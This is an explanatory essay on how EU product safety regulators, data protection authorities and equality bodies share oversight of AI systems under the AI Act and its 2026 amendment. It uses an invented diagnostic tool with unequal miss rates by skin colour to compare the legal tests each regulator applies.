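# Product safety regulators and rights bodies overseeing the same AI system

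## The two kinds of regulator and the laws they apply

In the European Union, an employer that uses artificial intelligence to rank job applicants and the company that built the software may both have to answer to several public authorities at once. The data protection authority can investigate how the software uses applicants' personal data. An equality body, which assists victims of discrimination, can take up the case of an applicant who suspects that the ranking disadvantaged women or older people. A market surveillance authority, the national office that checks products already on sale, can examine the software under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), although most of the rules it would apply to hiring software do not start until December 2027.

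Market surveillance authorities are product safety regulators. They check whether products meet safety law and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall those that don't. Data protection authorities and equality bodies are rights bodies, meaning public bodies that enforce or supervise fundamental rights law. For a long time the two kinds of regulator had little reason to work together, since the first dealt mostly with products such as toys, lifts and heart valves, and the second with personal records and complaints. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, gives both a role in overseeing the same AI systems.

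### How product safety law works

EU product law exists largely to let goods cross borders. The European Commission's *'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the standard manual on the subject, opens with a chapter on the free movement of goods. If each country had its own safety rules for toys, a toy maker would face different tests in each one. Under common rules, a toy that passes can be sold throughout the EU.

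The early common rules were very detailed. According to *The Blue Guide*, a Commission presentation (Deli-Vidács, 2024), the "New Approach" of 1985 kept only "essential requirements" in legislation and moved the detail into technical standards. A common framework for conformity assessment, accreditation and market surveillance followed in 2008, and a new regulation on market surveillance in 2019.

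An essential requirement states a result and leaves the method open. For example, Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't set a figure. The test methods are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write. A company may prove compliance some other way. If it follows the standards, it gains what the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance for businesses calls a "presumption of conformity", so an authority has to start by assuming that the product meets the rules.

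Before a product is sold, it goes through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets its requirements. For many products the manufacturer may do this alone, but where the law demands an outside check, an independent organisation called a notified body carries it out. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines the marking as the provider's own indication of conformity, though people often take it for a government approval. In most sectors no public official has examined the product by this point.

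Market surveillance authorities come in afterwards. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that they can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties, and that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to them. The heaviest measures are withdrawal, which keeps a product still in the supply chain off the market, and recall, which applies to products users already have. Recalling an AI system can simply mean disabling it.

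Which rules apply depends largely on the product's intended purpose, which the provider defines in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Image-analysis software is a medical device if its maker sells it for detecting tumours, but not if the maker sells it for sorting holiday photographs. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Product law puts most of its duties on the provider.

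### What rights bodies do

Rights bodies apply laws that focus on the person. The highest-ranking of these is the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which guarantees rights including the protection of personal data (Article 8) and freedom from discrimination (Article 21). The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and national governments when they implement EU law, so a rights body dealing with a private employer works mostly with more specific legislation.

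Data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, with or without AI. They are independent of government, hear complaints from individuals, open their own investigations, and can order an organisation to change or stop its use of the data. The GDPR also gives people rights over significant decisions that a machine makes alone. A rejected job applicant might invoke these rights if no human looked at the application. The employer is usually the main target, because the GDPR puts most responsibility on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

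Equality law is less uniform. One EU directive from 2000 forbids discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin at work and in education, housing and services. Another from the same year covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Separate directives cover sex. All of these forbid indirect discrimination, which is a neutral rule or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A ranking formula that ignores sex can still discriminate indirectly, for example by marking down gaps in employment.

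Equality bodies assist people who bring such complaints, investigate, and in some countries decide cases themselves. National human rights institutions have a wider brief and usually weaker powers. They monitor, advise governments and publish reports. Ombudsmen mostly handle complaints about public administration. Article 77 of the AI Act gives listed rights bodies special access to information about AI systems, and these bodies can vary widely even within one country. Ireland's list, given in the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act*, includes the Data Protection Commission, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, the electoral commission, the Environmental Protection Agency and four ombudsmen.

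One office can be both a product safety regulator and a rights body. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, is also their market surveillance authority for AI. The European Commission's list of national contact points for market surveillance names a cybersecurity agency for Italy, a consumer protection office for Latvia and, pending final adoption, the data protection commission for Luxembourg. The two terms therefore describe functions, and an authority's title is a poor guide to which function it is performing.

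### How the AI Act joins the two

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it none over AI as such. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. According to the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), Article 16, on data protection, supports only a few rules on police use of biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual risk assessment. Because its main legal basis concerns the internal market, the Act takes over the 2008 framework for products, with its conformity assessments, notified bodies, CE marking and market surveillance.

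The EU AI Act has much broader aims than a law on lifts. It seeks a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and it includes democracy and the rule of law among the things to protect. Its definition of a "serious incident" likewise covers deaths and serious harm to health as well as infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

Some lawyers doubt that the EU's power to regulate the market is a sufficient basis for a law that protects rights. In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marusvić cites the Court of Justice's first ruling on tobacco advertising, which bars the use of Article 114 where a law's real purpose lies elsewhere and market harmonisation is only incidental. The AI Act is open to that objection because it uses market rules to address privacy and discrimination. But the same ruling allows the EU to act against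 future obstacles to trade if they are likely and the measure is designed to prevent them. The Act's recitals justify it on the ground that some member states had already begun to explore AI rules of their own. Marusvić concludes that the EU is building a regulated market for AI, with the protection of rights among its rules. That reading fits the text better than the view that the Act is a rights law presented as market regulation.

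Marusvić also has a more practical worry, that conformity assessment may turn questions of rights into technical and procedural ones and protect rights less well than human rights law would. This worry has some force for hiring software, because whether a formula that disadvantages older applicants is objectively justified depends on the job and the employer, which a provider does not know when it tests its product before sale.

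The Act deals with this mainly by leaving other law unchanged. Under recital 9, it complements existing law on data protection, consumer protection, employment and product safety, and all the rights and remedies in that law still apply in full. Under recital 10, it does not seek to affect the tasks and powers of data protection authorities. A CE marking on hiring software therefore does not make the employer immune from a GDPR complaint or a discrimination claim.

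### The tiers of the AI Act

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans practices in the highest category. The European Commission counts nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

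High-risk systems may be sold if they meet strict requirements on matters such as risk management, the quality of training data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, including hiring, education, access to essential services, law enforcement and migration. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which the laws listed in Annex I require an outside conformity assessment, as they do for many medical devices. Of the Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently need a notified body, so a company that sells hiring software will assess its own product.

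The next tier down imposes transparency duties. For example, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic content as such. Most AI software falls outside these tiers and has no specific requirements beyond a general duty to train staff.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. Providers of these models must document them and publish a summary of their training content, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had sole responsibility for supervising certain AI systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying model.

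### The 2026 amendment and the timetable

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. They did not, because the standards and authorities that product law relies on were not ready. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023 and says they missed the August 2025 target. Governments were also late to name authorities. On 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, only nine of the 27 member states had named both their market surveillance authorities and the authorities that appoint notified bodies, and six had named neither. All 27 had named their rights bodies, which was easier because those bodies already existed.

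The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives both delays as its reasons for moving the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The timetable below includes its changes and the transitional dates in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

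| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans; AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including transparency duties; enforcement begins for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
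| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models from before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment changed the Act's requirements as well as its dates. An AI component that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery has moved to a group of products to which the Act hardly applies directly, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can lift particular AI Act duties where the sector's own law gives equivalent protection, and has until August 2027 to specify the cases. Smaller companies get lighter paperwork. The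 literacy duty used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now requires only measures to support that understanding.

Two changes directly affect rights bodies. They now obtain documents under Article 77 through the market surveillance authority, but keep any power they have under other law to go straight to a company. The amendment also extends permission to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin or health, to find and correct bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems had this permission; now deployers and providers of other systems and models have it too, under strict safeguards. Testing a ranking formula for ethnic bias is hard without data on people's ethnicity, and data protection law otherwise severely restricts the use of such data. Changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case's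 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) was published.

In December 2026, the bans, the literacy duty, the transparency duties and the rules for newer general-purpose models apply. According to the European Commission, authorities have been able to enforce all but the newest of these requirements since August. The market surveillance authority can still do little about the hiring software. It could act if an employer used the software to infer its employees' emotions from video, or if a recruitment chatbot passed for a human. It could not yet demand proof that the ranking is accurate or that the provider tested it for bias. The data protection authority and the equality body already have their full powers. For medical software, only the AI-specific requirements are missing, because EU medical device law already applies.

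Some hiring software may never come under the high-risk rules. Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, as are further units of the same type and model. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, and AI components of certain large-scale EU IT systems must comply by the end of that year. Neither deadline covers software built for private employers, so a private employer could keep using an unchanged 2027 product for years, subject only to the GDPR, equality law and the Act's general rules.

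## How each regulator decides that something is wrong

A market surveillance authority, an equality body and a data protection authority can disagree about the same AI system without any of them being wrong. The market surveillance authority compares the system with legal requirements and the provider's claims. The equality body compares how groups of people fare, and the data protection authority checks whether an organisation had the right to use people's data as it did. Each follows its own sequence of steps, and a case can end at any step.

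### The product safety test

A product safety regulator starts from the system's intended purpose, since a product is safe or unsafe only for some use. That purpose includes the setting and the kinds of people the system is meant for. The AI Act, whose definitions Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 changes, defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A tool meant to flag suspicious X-rays for a radiologist therefore hasn't failed just because it can't replace the radiologist.

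The provider can't rely on its instructions alone. It also has to deal with "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, if the instructions tell doctors to review every result, but busy doctors predictably stop reviewing the negative ones, the provider has to plan for that.

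For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to estimate their size. "Risk" means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which is practically the definition in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The provider must then remove or reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it can't remove, and give the deployer information and, where necessary, training. Finally, it must judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

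Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it excludes a danger that comes purely from how a hospital organises its follow-up appointments. The Act also gives no figure for "acceptable" risk. EU medical device law at least specifies that the risk must be weighed against the benefit to the patient. A heart valve that fails in a few patients can be a good product if patients would die without it.

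Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised how the draft Act handled this judgment. The draft required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible", and they thought any stopping point under that rule would be arbitrary. They preferred a reasonableness standard, under which providers openly weigh the costs and benefits of further reduction. They also argued that deciding what is acceptable always involves values, so regulators and other people with a legitimate say about rights should take part. The final wording, "technically feasible", changes the stopping point but doesn't explain it much better, and under Article 9 the provider still makes the initial judgment.

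The market surveillance authority comes in after this and mostly reviews the provider's work. It can find that the provider skipped a requirement, that the system doesn't do what the provider claims, or that the system presents a risk despite meeting every requirement. If the provider followed a harmonised standard, the authority starts from the presumption of conformity and has to explain why following the standard wasn't enough. Its findings are about the product, so it doesn't need an injured patient or even a complaint.

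### The discrimination test

Most discrimination cases about software will probably concern indirect discrimination, because few developers write formulas that explicitly treat people worse for their ethnic origin or sex. The EU's race equality directive of 2000 is a convenient example because it covers healthcare as well as work.

A claimant needs a protected ground, which under this directive means racial or ethnic origin. Poverty and postcode are not protected grounds, although a rule about postcodes can be indirect discrimination if it mainly disadvantages one ethnic group. The claimant must also be compared with people in a similar position. If the claim is about diagnoses that a tool missed, the sensible comparison is between patients who all have the disease. Including healthy people would make any tool's miss rate look lower, because they have no disease to miss.

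The directive sets no percentage for the next element, "particular disadvantage". In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about electricity meters that a Bulgarian supplier had hung out of reach in a mostly Roma district, the Court of Justice held that the disadvantage must fall particularly on people of one ethnic origin but need not be especially serious. By contrast, United States agencies apply a "four-fifths rule" in hiring cases, under which they generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

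Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent must prove that it did not break the law. Statistics can be enough to establish those facts where national rules allow them. This helps people affected by AI systems, who rarely see the software or its error rates. Member states need not apply the rule in proceedings where the court or competent body investigates the facts itself, so it may not apply before an equality body with its own investigative powers.

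The respondent can still win by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means. The means are not necessary, and the defence fails, if another workable method would serve the aim with less disadvantage. The race directive provides no such general defence for direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of the protected ground. Intention is irrelevant to indirect discrimination.

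The same test report could support opposite presumptions under the two kinds of law. A provider that followed the standards is presumed to conform with product safety law, while a hospital whose software fails one ethnic group more often may be presumed to have discriminated under equality law.

### The data protection test

A data protection authority can find a violation only if someone processes personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The GDPR doesn't apply to a truly anonymous image. To process personal data, the controller needs one of six lawful bases, such as consent or a task in the public interest. Processing health data or data that reveal ethnic origin also requires a special exception, for example the one for medical diagnosis.

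Even with a lawful basis, the controller may use only the data that its stated purpose requires, and it can't freely reuse that data for another purpose. Photographing a patient to diagnose her doesn't give a hospital the right to let a software company train on the photograph.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes this principle from "statistical accuracy", which is how often an AI system gives the right answer. A system can make mistakes and still comply, provided that the organisation records its outputs as predictions and doesn't treat them as facts. The fairness principle gives an authority more room to find a breach. Under Recital 71, which covers profiling, controllers should minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects, though the recital itself isn't binding.

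Data protection law also requires a controller to assess the impact before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for individuals. If the risk stays high after mitigation, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci contrasts this with the fundamental rights impact assessment in the AI Act. He points out that only some deployers have to carry out that assessment, and that no authority has to review a worrying result before the system is used.

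### An invented diagnostic tool

In an invented example, a company sells hospitals a program that looks for a disease in photographs of the skin. The company claims 90% sensitivity, meaning that the program detects 90% of patients who have the disease. In a test on 10,000 such patients, 9,000 have lighter skin and 1,000 have darker skin. The company later retrains the program and repeats the test.

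| | Original version | Retrained version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detected, lighter skin | 8,370 of 9,000 (93%) | 8,100 of 9,000 (90%) |
| Detected, darker skin | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
| Detected, all patients | 9,120 of 10,000 (91.2%) | 8,980 of 10,000 (89.8%) |
| Missed, lighter skin | 630 (7%) | 900 (10%) |
| Missed, darker skin | 250 (25%) | 120 (12%) |
| Missed, all patients | 880 | 1,020 |

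The original version performs better overall than claimed but still misses a quarter of the patients with darker skin. The overall figure doesn't show this because lighter-skinned patients account for nine tenths of the weight in the average. The retrained version finds 130 more cases among patients with darker skin but misses 270 more among patients with lighter skin, so it misses 140 more in total.

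A market surveillance authority that checked only the claim would pass the original version and fail the retrained one. That failure is debatable, because with 10,000 patients the 95% confidence interval around 89.8% runs from about 89.2% to 90.4%, so the true sensitivity could still be 90%. Whether the retrained version fails depends on whether the company promised a minimum or an estimate. The company could also settle the question by lowering the claim to 89%.

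Article 10 of the AI Act changes what the authority has to check. It applies to medical devices from August 2028, unless the Commission limits it before then. It requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people the system covers. The provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give the system's performance for specific groups, where appropriate.

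A company that had published only the 91.2% figure would fail these duties. Its retrained version would also count against it, as evidence that the company could have removed most of the gap. The retrained version would be much easier to defend if sold with a claim of 89% overall and separate figures for each group. The duties on groups therefore reverse the ranking of the two versions.

Article 10 sets no maximum gap between groups' error rates and doesn't require them to be equal. The company could keep selling the original version, document the difference, warn hospitals about it, and argue that retraining would cause 140 more missed cases. An authority could answer that missing one patient in four is not an acceptable residual risk for any group, but the Act contains no number to support that.

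The company could instead narrow the intended purpose to patients with lighter skin. The claim could then rise to 93%, and the gap would no longer appear in the file. The market surveillance authority might have little to object to, unless hospitals would predictably use the program on everyone anyway. For an equality body, the narrower purpose could make things worse, because a hospital would be offering a fast and accurate test to only some of its patients and would have to show that the others got something equally good.

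Finding the gap requires data on skin colour, which can reveal ethnic origin. The AI Act's permission to use such data to detect bias, now in Article 4a, applies only if the company shows that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. The company must also limit reuse, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In the recitals to its July amendment, the European Union justifies this by treating bias detection as a substantial public interest, a phrase used in a GDPR exception. The EU's data protection authorities had urged in January that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. Article 4a allows providers of systems that are not high-risk to use such data but does not require them to look for bias.

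An equality body would examine the original version first. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 18 percentage points in samples of this size. The disadvantage looks larger if the body counts missed diagnoses than if it counts detections. Patients with darker skin are about 3.6 times as likely to have their disease missed, but their detection rate is 81% of the other group's, so the program would narrowly pass the American four-fifths rule. Counting misses makes more sense here, because the missed diagnosis is the harm.

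The hospital would then have to justify its use of the program. Finding as many cases as possible is a legitimate aim, and the hospital could argue that the retrained version serves it less well. But each workable alternative makes it harder to call the original arrangement necessary. The hospital could run the original version on patients with lighter skin and the retrained version on patients with darker skin, which would miss only 750 cases, fewer than either version alone. That would mean sorting patients by skin colour, which raises a question of direct discrimination even if every group does at least as well as before. Without sorting patients, a specialist could instead recheck negative results whenever the photograph was poor or the program's confidence score was low.

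An equality body would have a weak case against the retrained version. The remaining gap is two percentage points, and a gap at least that large would turn up a little under 5% of the time even if the program treated both groups alike, so the evidence of any difference is weak.

Equality law also fails to catch some faults. If a program missed 25% of all patients, whatever their skin colour, an equality body would find no difference between groups. The market surveillance authority would stop that program, because the 90% claim would be false.

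A data protection authority would see little difference between the two versions, because both use the same photographs for the same purpose. It would take more interest in the retraining, especially where the company got the additional photographs and whether the patients' hospital had a lawful basis for handing them over. A patient whose disease the program missed could demand a correction if her record stated that she was healthy, but not if it stated that the program had found nothing, because that is true. In principle, the authority could also treat the unequal miss rates as unfair processing.

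The figures in the example leave out false alarms. A program that flagged everyone would have perfect sensitivity and no gap between groups. Lowering the program's threshold for all patients might therefore help people with darker skin without causing anyone to miss a diagnosis, though with more unnecessary biopsies. A regulator would need each group's false alarm rate to judge whether that trade was worth making.

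### Whether the two traditions fit together

In *The EU AI Act*, a 2022 working paper revised in 2023, the law scholars Almada and Petit called the draft Act a "legal medley" of product safety and fundamental rights law. They argued that the mixture can fail if lawmakers ignore the structural differences between the two. They organised the argument around three themes from research on law and technology. The first is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the rules. The second is a mismatch between means and ends, which arises when lawmakers use an instrument for a goal it wasn't built for, as the EU does here by using safety law to protect rights. The third is institutional path dependence, the tendency of authorities to keep working in the way that suited their earlier tasks.

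By the time Almada and Petit (2025) published the final article under the same main title, the Act had become law. They kept pacing and path dependence but replaced the mismatch with the "regulatory lens", the idea that a legal framework affects which features of a technology the framework's users notice. They expected the resulting problems to need attention in implementing the Act and in later legislation.

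A product tester would naturally judge the diagnostic program by its overall sensitivity, and by that measure the original version looks fine. Its fault appears only when the results are broken down by patients' skin colour. Article 10 requires the provider to do this, so the drafters dealt with this particular problem. It is harder for a law to change an authority's old habits. An authority that has spent decades checking electrical goods may confirm that a bias examination was done without knowing whether it was any good.

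For other writers, the difficulty is measurement. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, observed that EU risk law usually deals with physical harms that scientists can measure, whereas the draft AI Act dealt with threats to human rights that are difficult to quantify. They questioned what evidence the Commission had for its proposal. The invented program is a partial counterexample, since its missed diagnoses can be counted by skin colour. But it is an easy case, because a biopsy eventually shows who had the disease. *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), singles out decisions on public benefits and asylum as areas where AI can profoundly affect rights. Asylum decisions have no equivalent of the biopsy, and without an agreed right answer, nobody can calculate a reliable error rate for each group.

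*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies the step from health and safety to fundamental rights as one of the Act's main uncertainties. By contrast, it reports that data protection rules could build on known technical measures, tools and skills. It also identifies a problem in regulating AI as a single technology through authorities that each specialise in one sector.

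Gauci goes further. Drawing on work by Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, he argues that the Act is written in the language of rights but works as risk management. He compares it to anti-money-laundering law, under which banks assess their own risks and keep records for the supervisor. Environmental impact assessment, in his view, is a stronger model because it requires a decision in public before the project starts. He reads the Act as giving rights bodies access to documents and tests but no power to halt a system on rights grounds alone. He is right about the rights bodies' powers under the Act, but he leaves out the market surveillance authority, which can act against a compliant system that still presents a risk to fundamental rights, and the orders that a data protection authority can make under the GDPR.

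Pavlidis (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* that rights work in the Act as legal thresholds and procedural triggers. There is solid evidence for this in the Act, which bans some practices because they are incompatible with rights and under which a breach of rights law can count as a serious incident. A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules only if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, and a system that profiles people is never exempt. These provisions show that rights help decide which systems come under the strict rules, but not that a provider or an authority will judge a rights question well once the rules apply. Pavlidis expects challenges in implementation.

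The people an AI system affects have little part in these decisions. Edwards (2022), in *Regulating AI in Europe*, a paper with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, complained that the draft Act treated AI providers like makers of dishwashers. The maker of a dishwasher knows best how to make it safe, but an AI system's effects may depend as much on the people who adapt and use it. A company could sell the same facial recognition system for checking entry to a prison and for tracking shoppers, so nobody can assess its risk without knowing how it will be used. Edwards also objected that the people affected had no voice before sale and no right to complain afterwards. The final Act allowed complaints to market surveillance authorities and gave people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It did much less to give them a voice before sale, and no one would have to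 ask patients with darker skin, for example, whether a miss rate of 12% was acceptable to them.

### What technical standards can express

Those who think product law can absorb rights can reasonably reply that safety law has always had to turn vague goals into tests, and that "safe" is hardly more precise than "fair". *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* develops this view by connecting the Act's open terms to established principles, such as proportionality and the rule that a company should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, a company keeps reducing a risk until the burden of the next step would grossly outweigh its benefit. On this account, rights law sets the outer limit on acceptable risk, so if the bias left in a system amounts to systematic discrimination, the residual risk is unacceptable whatever the system's other merits.

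This works well for extreme cases but less well for the original diagnostic program. The provider has to judge the residual risk before sale, but whether the gap is unlawful depends partly on what each hospital does about it later. A hospital that rechecks doubtful results might have a good defence, while one that sends home every patient with a negative result might not.

Standards could still be very useful. A standard could require companies to publish detection and false alarm rates by skin tone, specify how to measure skin tone, and set a minimum number of patients for each group. The minimum matters because small groups make the rates uncertain. A detection rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way with 1,000 patients, but about 8.5 points with 100, so a company that tested only 100 could honestly report that it wasn't sure how large the problem was.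 Requirements like these would have exposed the problem with the original version before any hospital bought it.

Setting a number for the largest permissible gap would be the hard part. Companies would welcome a limit, since even a gap just under it would bring the presumption of conformity. But a court hearing a discrimination claim would not have to follow it, and choosing it would mean deciding how much worse a service one ethnic group may receive. Edwards thought standards bodies should not make such decisions because they are unelected and dominated by industry. Marusvić's worry about turning rights into procedure also applies most strongly here. The Act's drafters seem to have foreseen this kind of failure, since the Commission may write its own "common specifications" if, among other reasons, the harmonised standards don't sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns.

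The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU product law, covers the security of connected products and avoids part of the problem through its wording. *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* notes that this law refers to risks to compliance with legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, rather than risks to the rights themselves. The AI Act uses similar wording in its definition of a serious incident, but requires providers to manage risks to the rights themselves. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an authority has to decide whether a product makes a breach of discrimination or data protection law likely. That is a clearer question, but the authority would usually need a rights body's help to answer it.

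### Whether a risk to a right can be tolerable

One objection to "acceptable residual risk" is that rights belong to individuals, so a benefit to other people can't justify an infringement. A patient with darker skin whose disease the original version misses does not benefit from the 270 extra cases it finds among patients with lighter skin.

Taken literally, the objection goes too far, because the Charter allows limits on most rights, provided they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate. According to *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Act's risk-based approach also aims at a proportionate balance, between the benefits of AI and the protection of safety, health and rights. The two traditions therefore differ less in whether they balance than in who does it and when. A provider that finds a residual risk acceptable makes that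 decision in advance, on behalf of people it will never meet. A hospital that wants to justify a disadvantage has to persuade a court, with evidence about its actual practice and the alternatives.

Probability also applies differently to the two kinds of harm. A provider can multiply the probability of a missed diagnosis by its severity. With discrimination, a gap exists for the whole group rather than for a random share of patients, and the hospital either can or can't justify it. But a provider can sensibly estimate the chance that a group it tested too little has an undetected gap, or that hospitals will use the program in a way they can't justify. In that sense a residual risk to a right is a coherent idea, and controllers have made similar estimates in GDPR impact assessments since 2018.

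EU lawmakers openly accepted some risk of harm in the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes. The ban covers systems made to generate such images, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The amendment's recitals describe the images as sexual violence, but treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider can therefore comply with the ban even if someone gets past its filters. The person in the picture has still been wronged. Whoever deliberately made the image may have broken the ban on use or the criminal law, and the victim keeps any remedies under national law.

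In the invented example, too, a market surveillance authority could accept the retrained program's two-point gap as a tolerable residual risk and close its file. A patient whom the program missed could still bring a discrimination claim. The claim might be weak, but the CE marking alone would not defeat it.

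## Which authority is responsible for which part of a system

An official who receives a complaint about an AI system must first work out which authority should handle it. Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which appoints and monitors notified bodies. A state may name many more. One market surveillance authority acts as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other governments, so its staff will probably face this question most often.

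Articles 74 and 75 determine which authority is responsible in most cases. The official should first ask whether the AI Office is responsible for the system, because if it is, the national market surveillance authorities are not. If it isn't, the official should ask whether the system belongs to a regulated product, whether a bank or insurer uses it for financial services, and whether it serves policing, migration control or the courts. Any other system falls to the authority the state has chosen for it. Complaints about a general-purpose model itself go directly to the Commission, and complaints about the EU's own institutions go to the European Data Protection Supervisor.

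### When the AI Office is responsible

The original Act gave the AI Office powers over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, which prints the old and new wording together, shows that those powers were not exclusive. The European Union's July 2026 amendment made them exclusive and widened them.

The AI Office now also supervises a system if its provider belongs to the same "undertaking" as the model's developer, so a company can't change its supervisor by selling a chatbot through a sister company. It also supervises any system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. These platforms and search engines have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the Commission under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online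 platforms. The Commission already supervises them under that law, and the amendment's recitals list consistency between the two regimes as a reason for the change.

Where the AI Office's competence rests on a shared developer, there are four exceptions. National authorities keep:

- systems related to Annex I products, such as medical devices and cars
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as safety components in the electricity or water supply
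- systems for the administration of justice
- certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves

The last exception is poorly worded. It covers these bodies' systems "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, so read literally, the exception does not cover police and border authorities. Applying the condition to financial institutions alone makes more sense, though even then few police forces would benefit, because if a force buys an analysis tool from a company that made both the tool and the model, the company is the provider and the AI Office supervises it.

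None of the exceptions applies to the rule on platforms. If a very large online marketplace integrated a bank's credit-scoring tool, the AI Office would therefore seem to be responsible for the tool, although a financial supervisor would otherwise be responsible under Article 74.

The AI Office's competence over deployers is narrower, covering only those that are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. The police force in the example stays under national supervision, so one wrong result could lead to two cases. The AI Office would examine whether the company had built and tested the tool properly, and the national authority whether officers had used it as instructed.

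A national authority that has good reason to suspect a provider supervised by the AI Office can send the Office a reasoned request through the contact point. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it intends to act or explain why it won't. If it declines, the Act does not return the case to the national authority. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before withdrawing a system from that country's market.

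Some systems under the AI Office's supervision, mainly biometric ones, need an outside check before sale, and the AI Office is responsible for that check too. It must entrust the work to notified bodies, but it still oversees the approval of systems it might later have to withdraw. The amendment provides for adequate resources for the AI Office "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on the EU's budget negotiations.

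### Products, finance and policing

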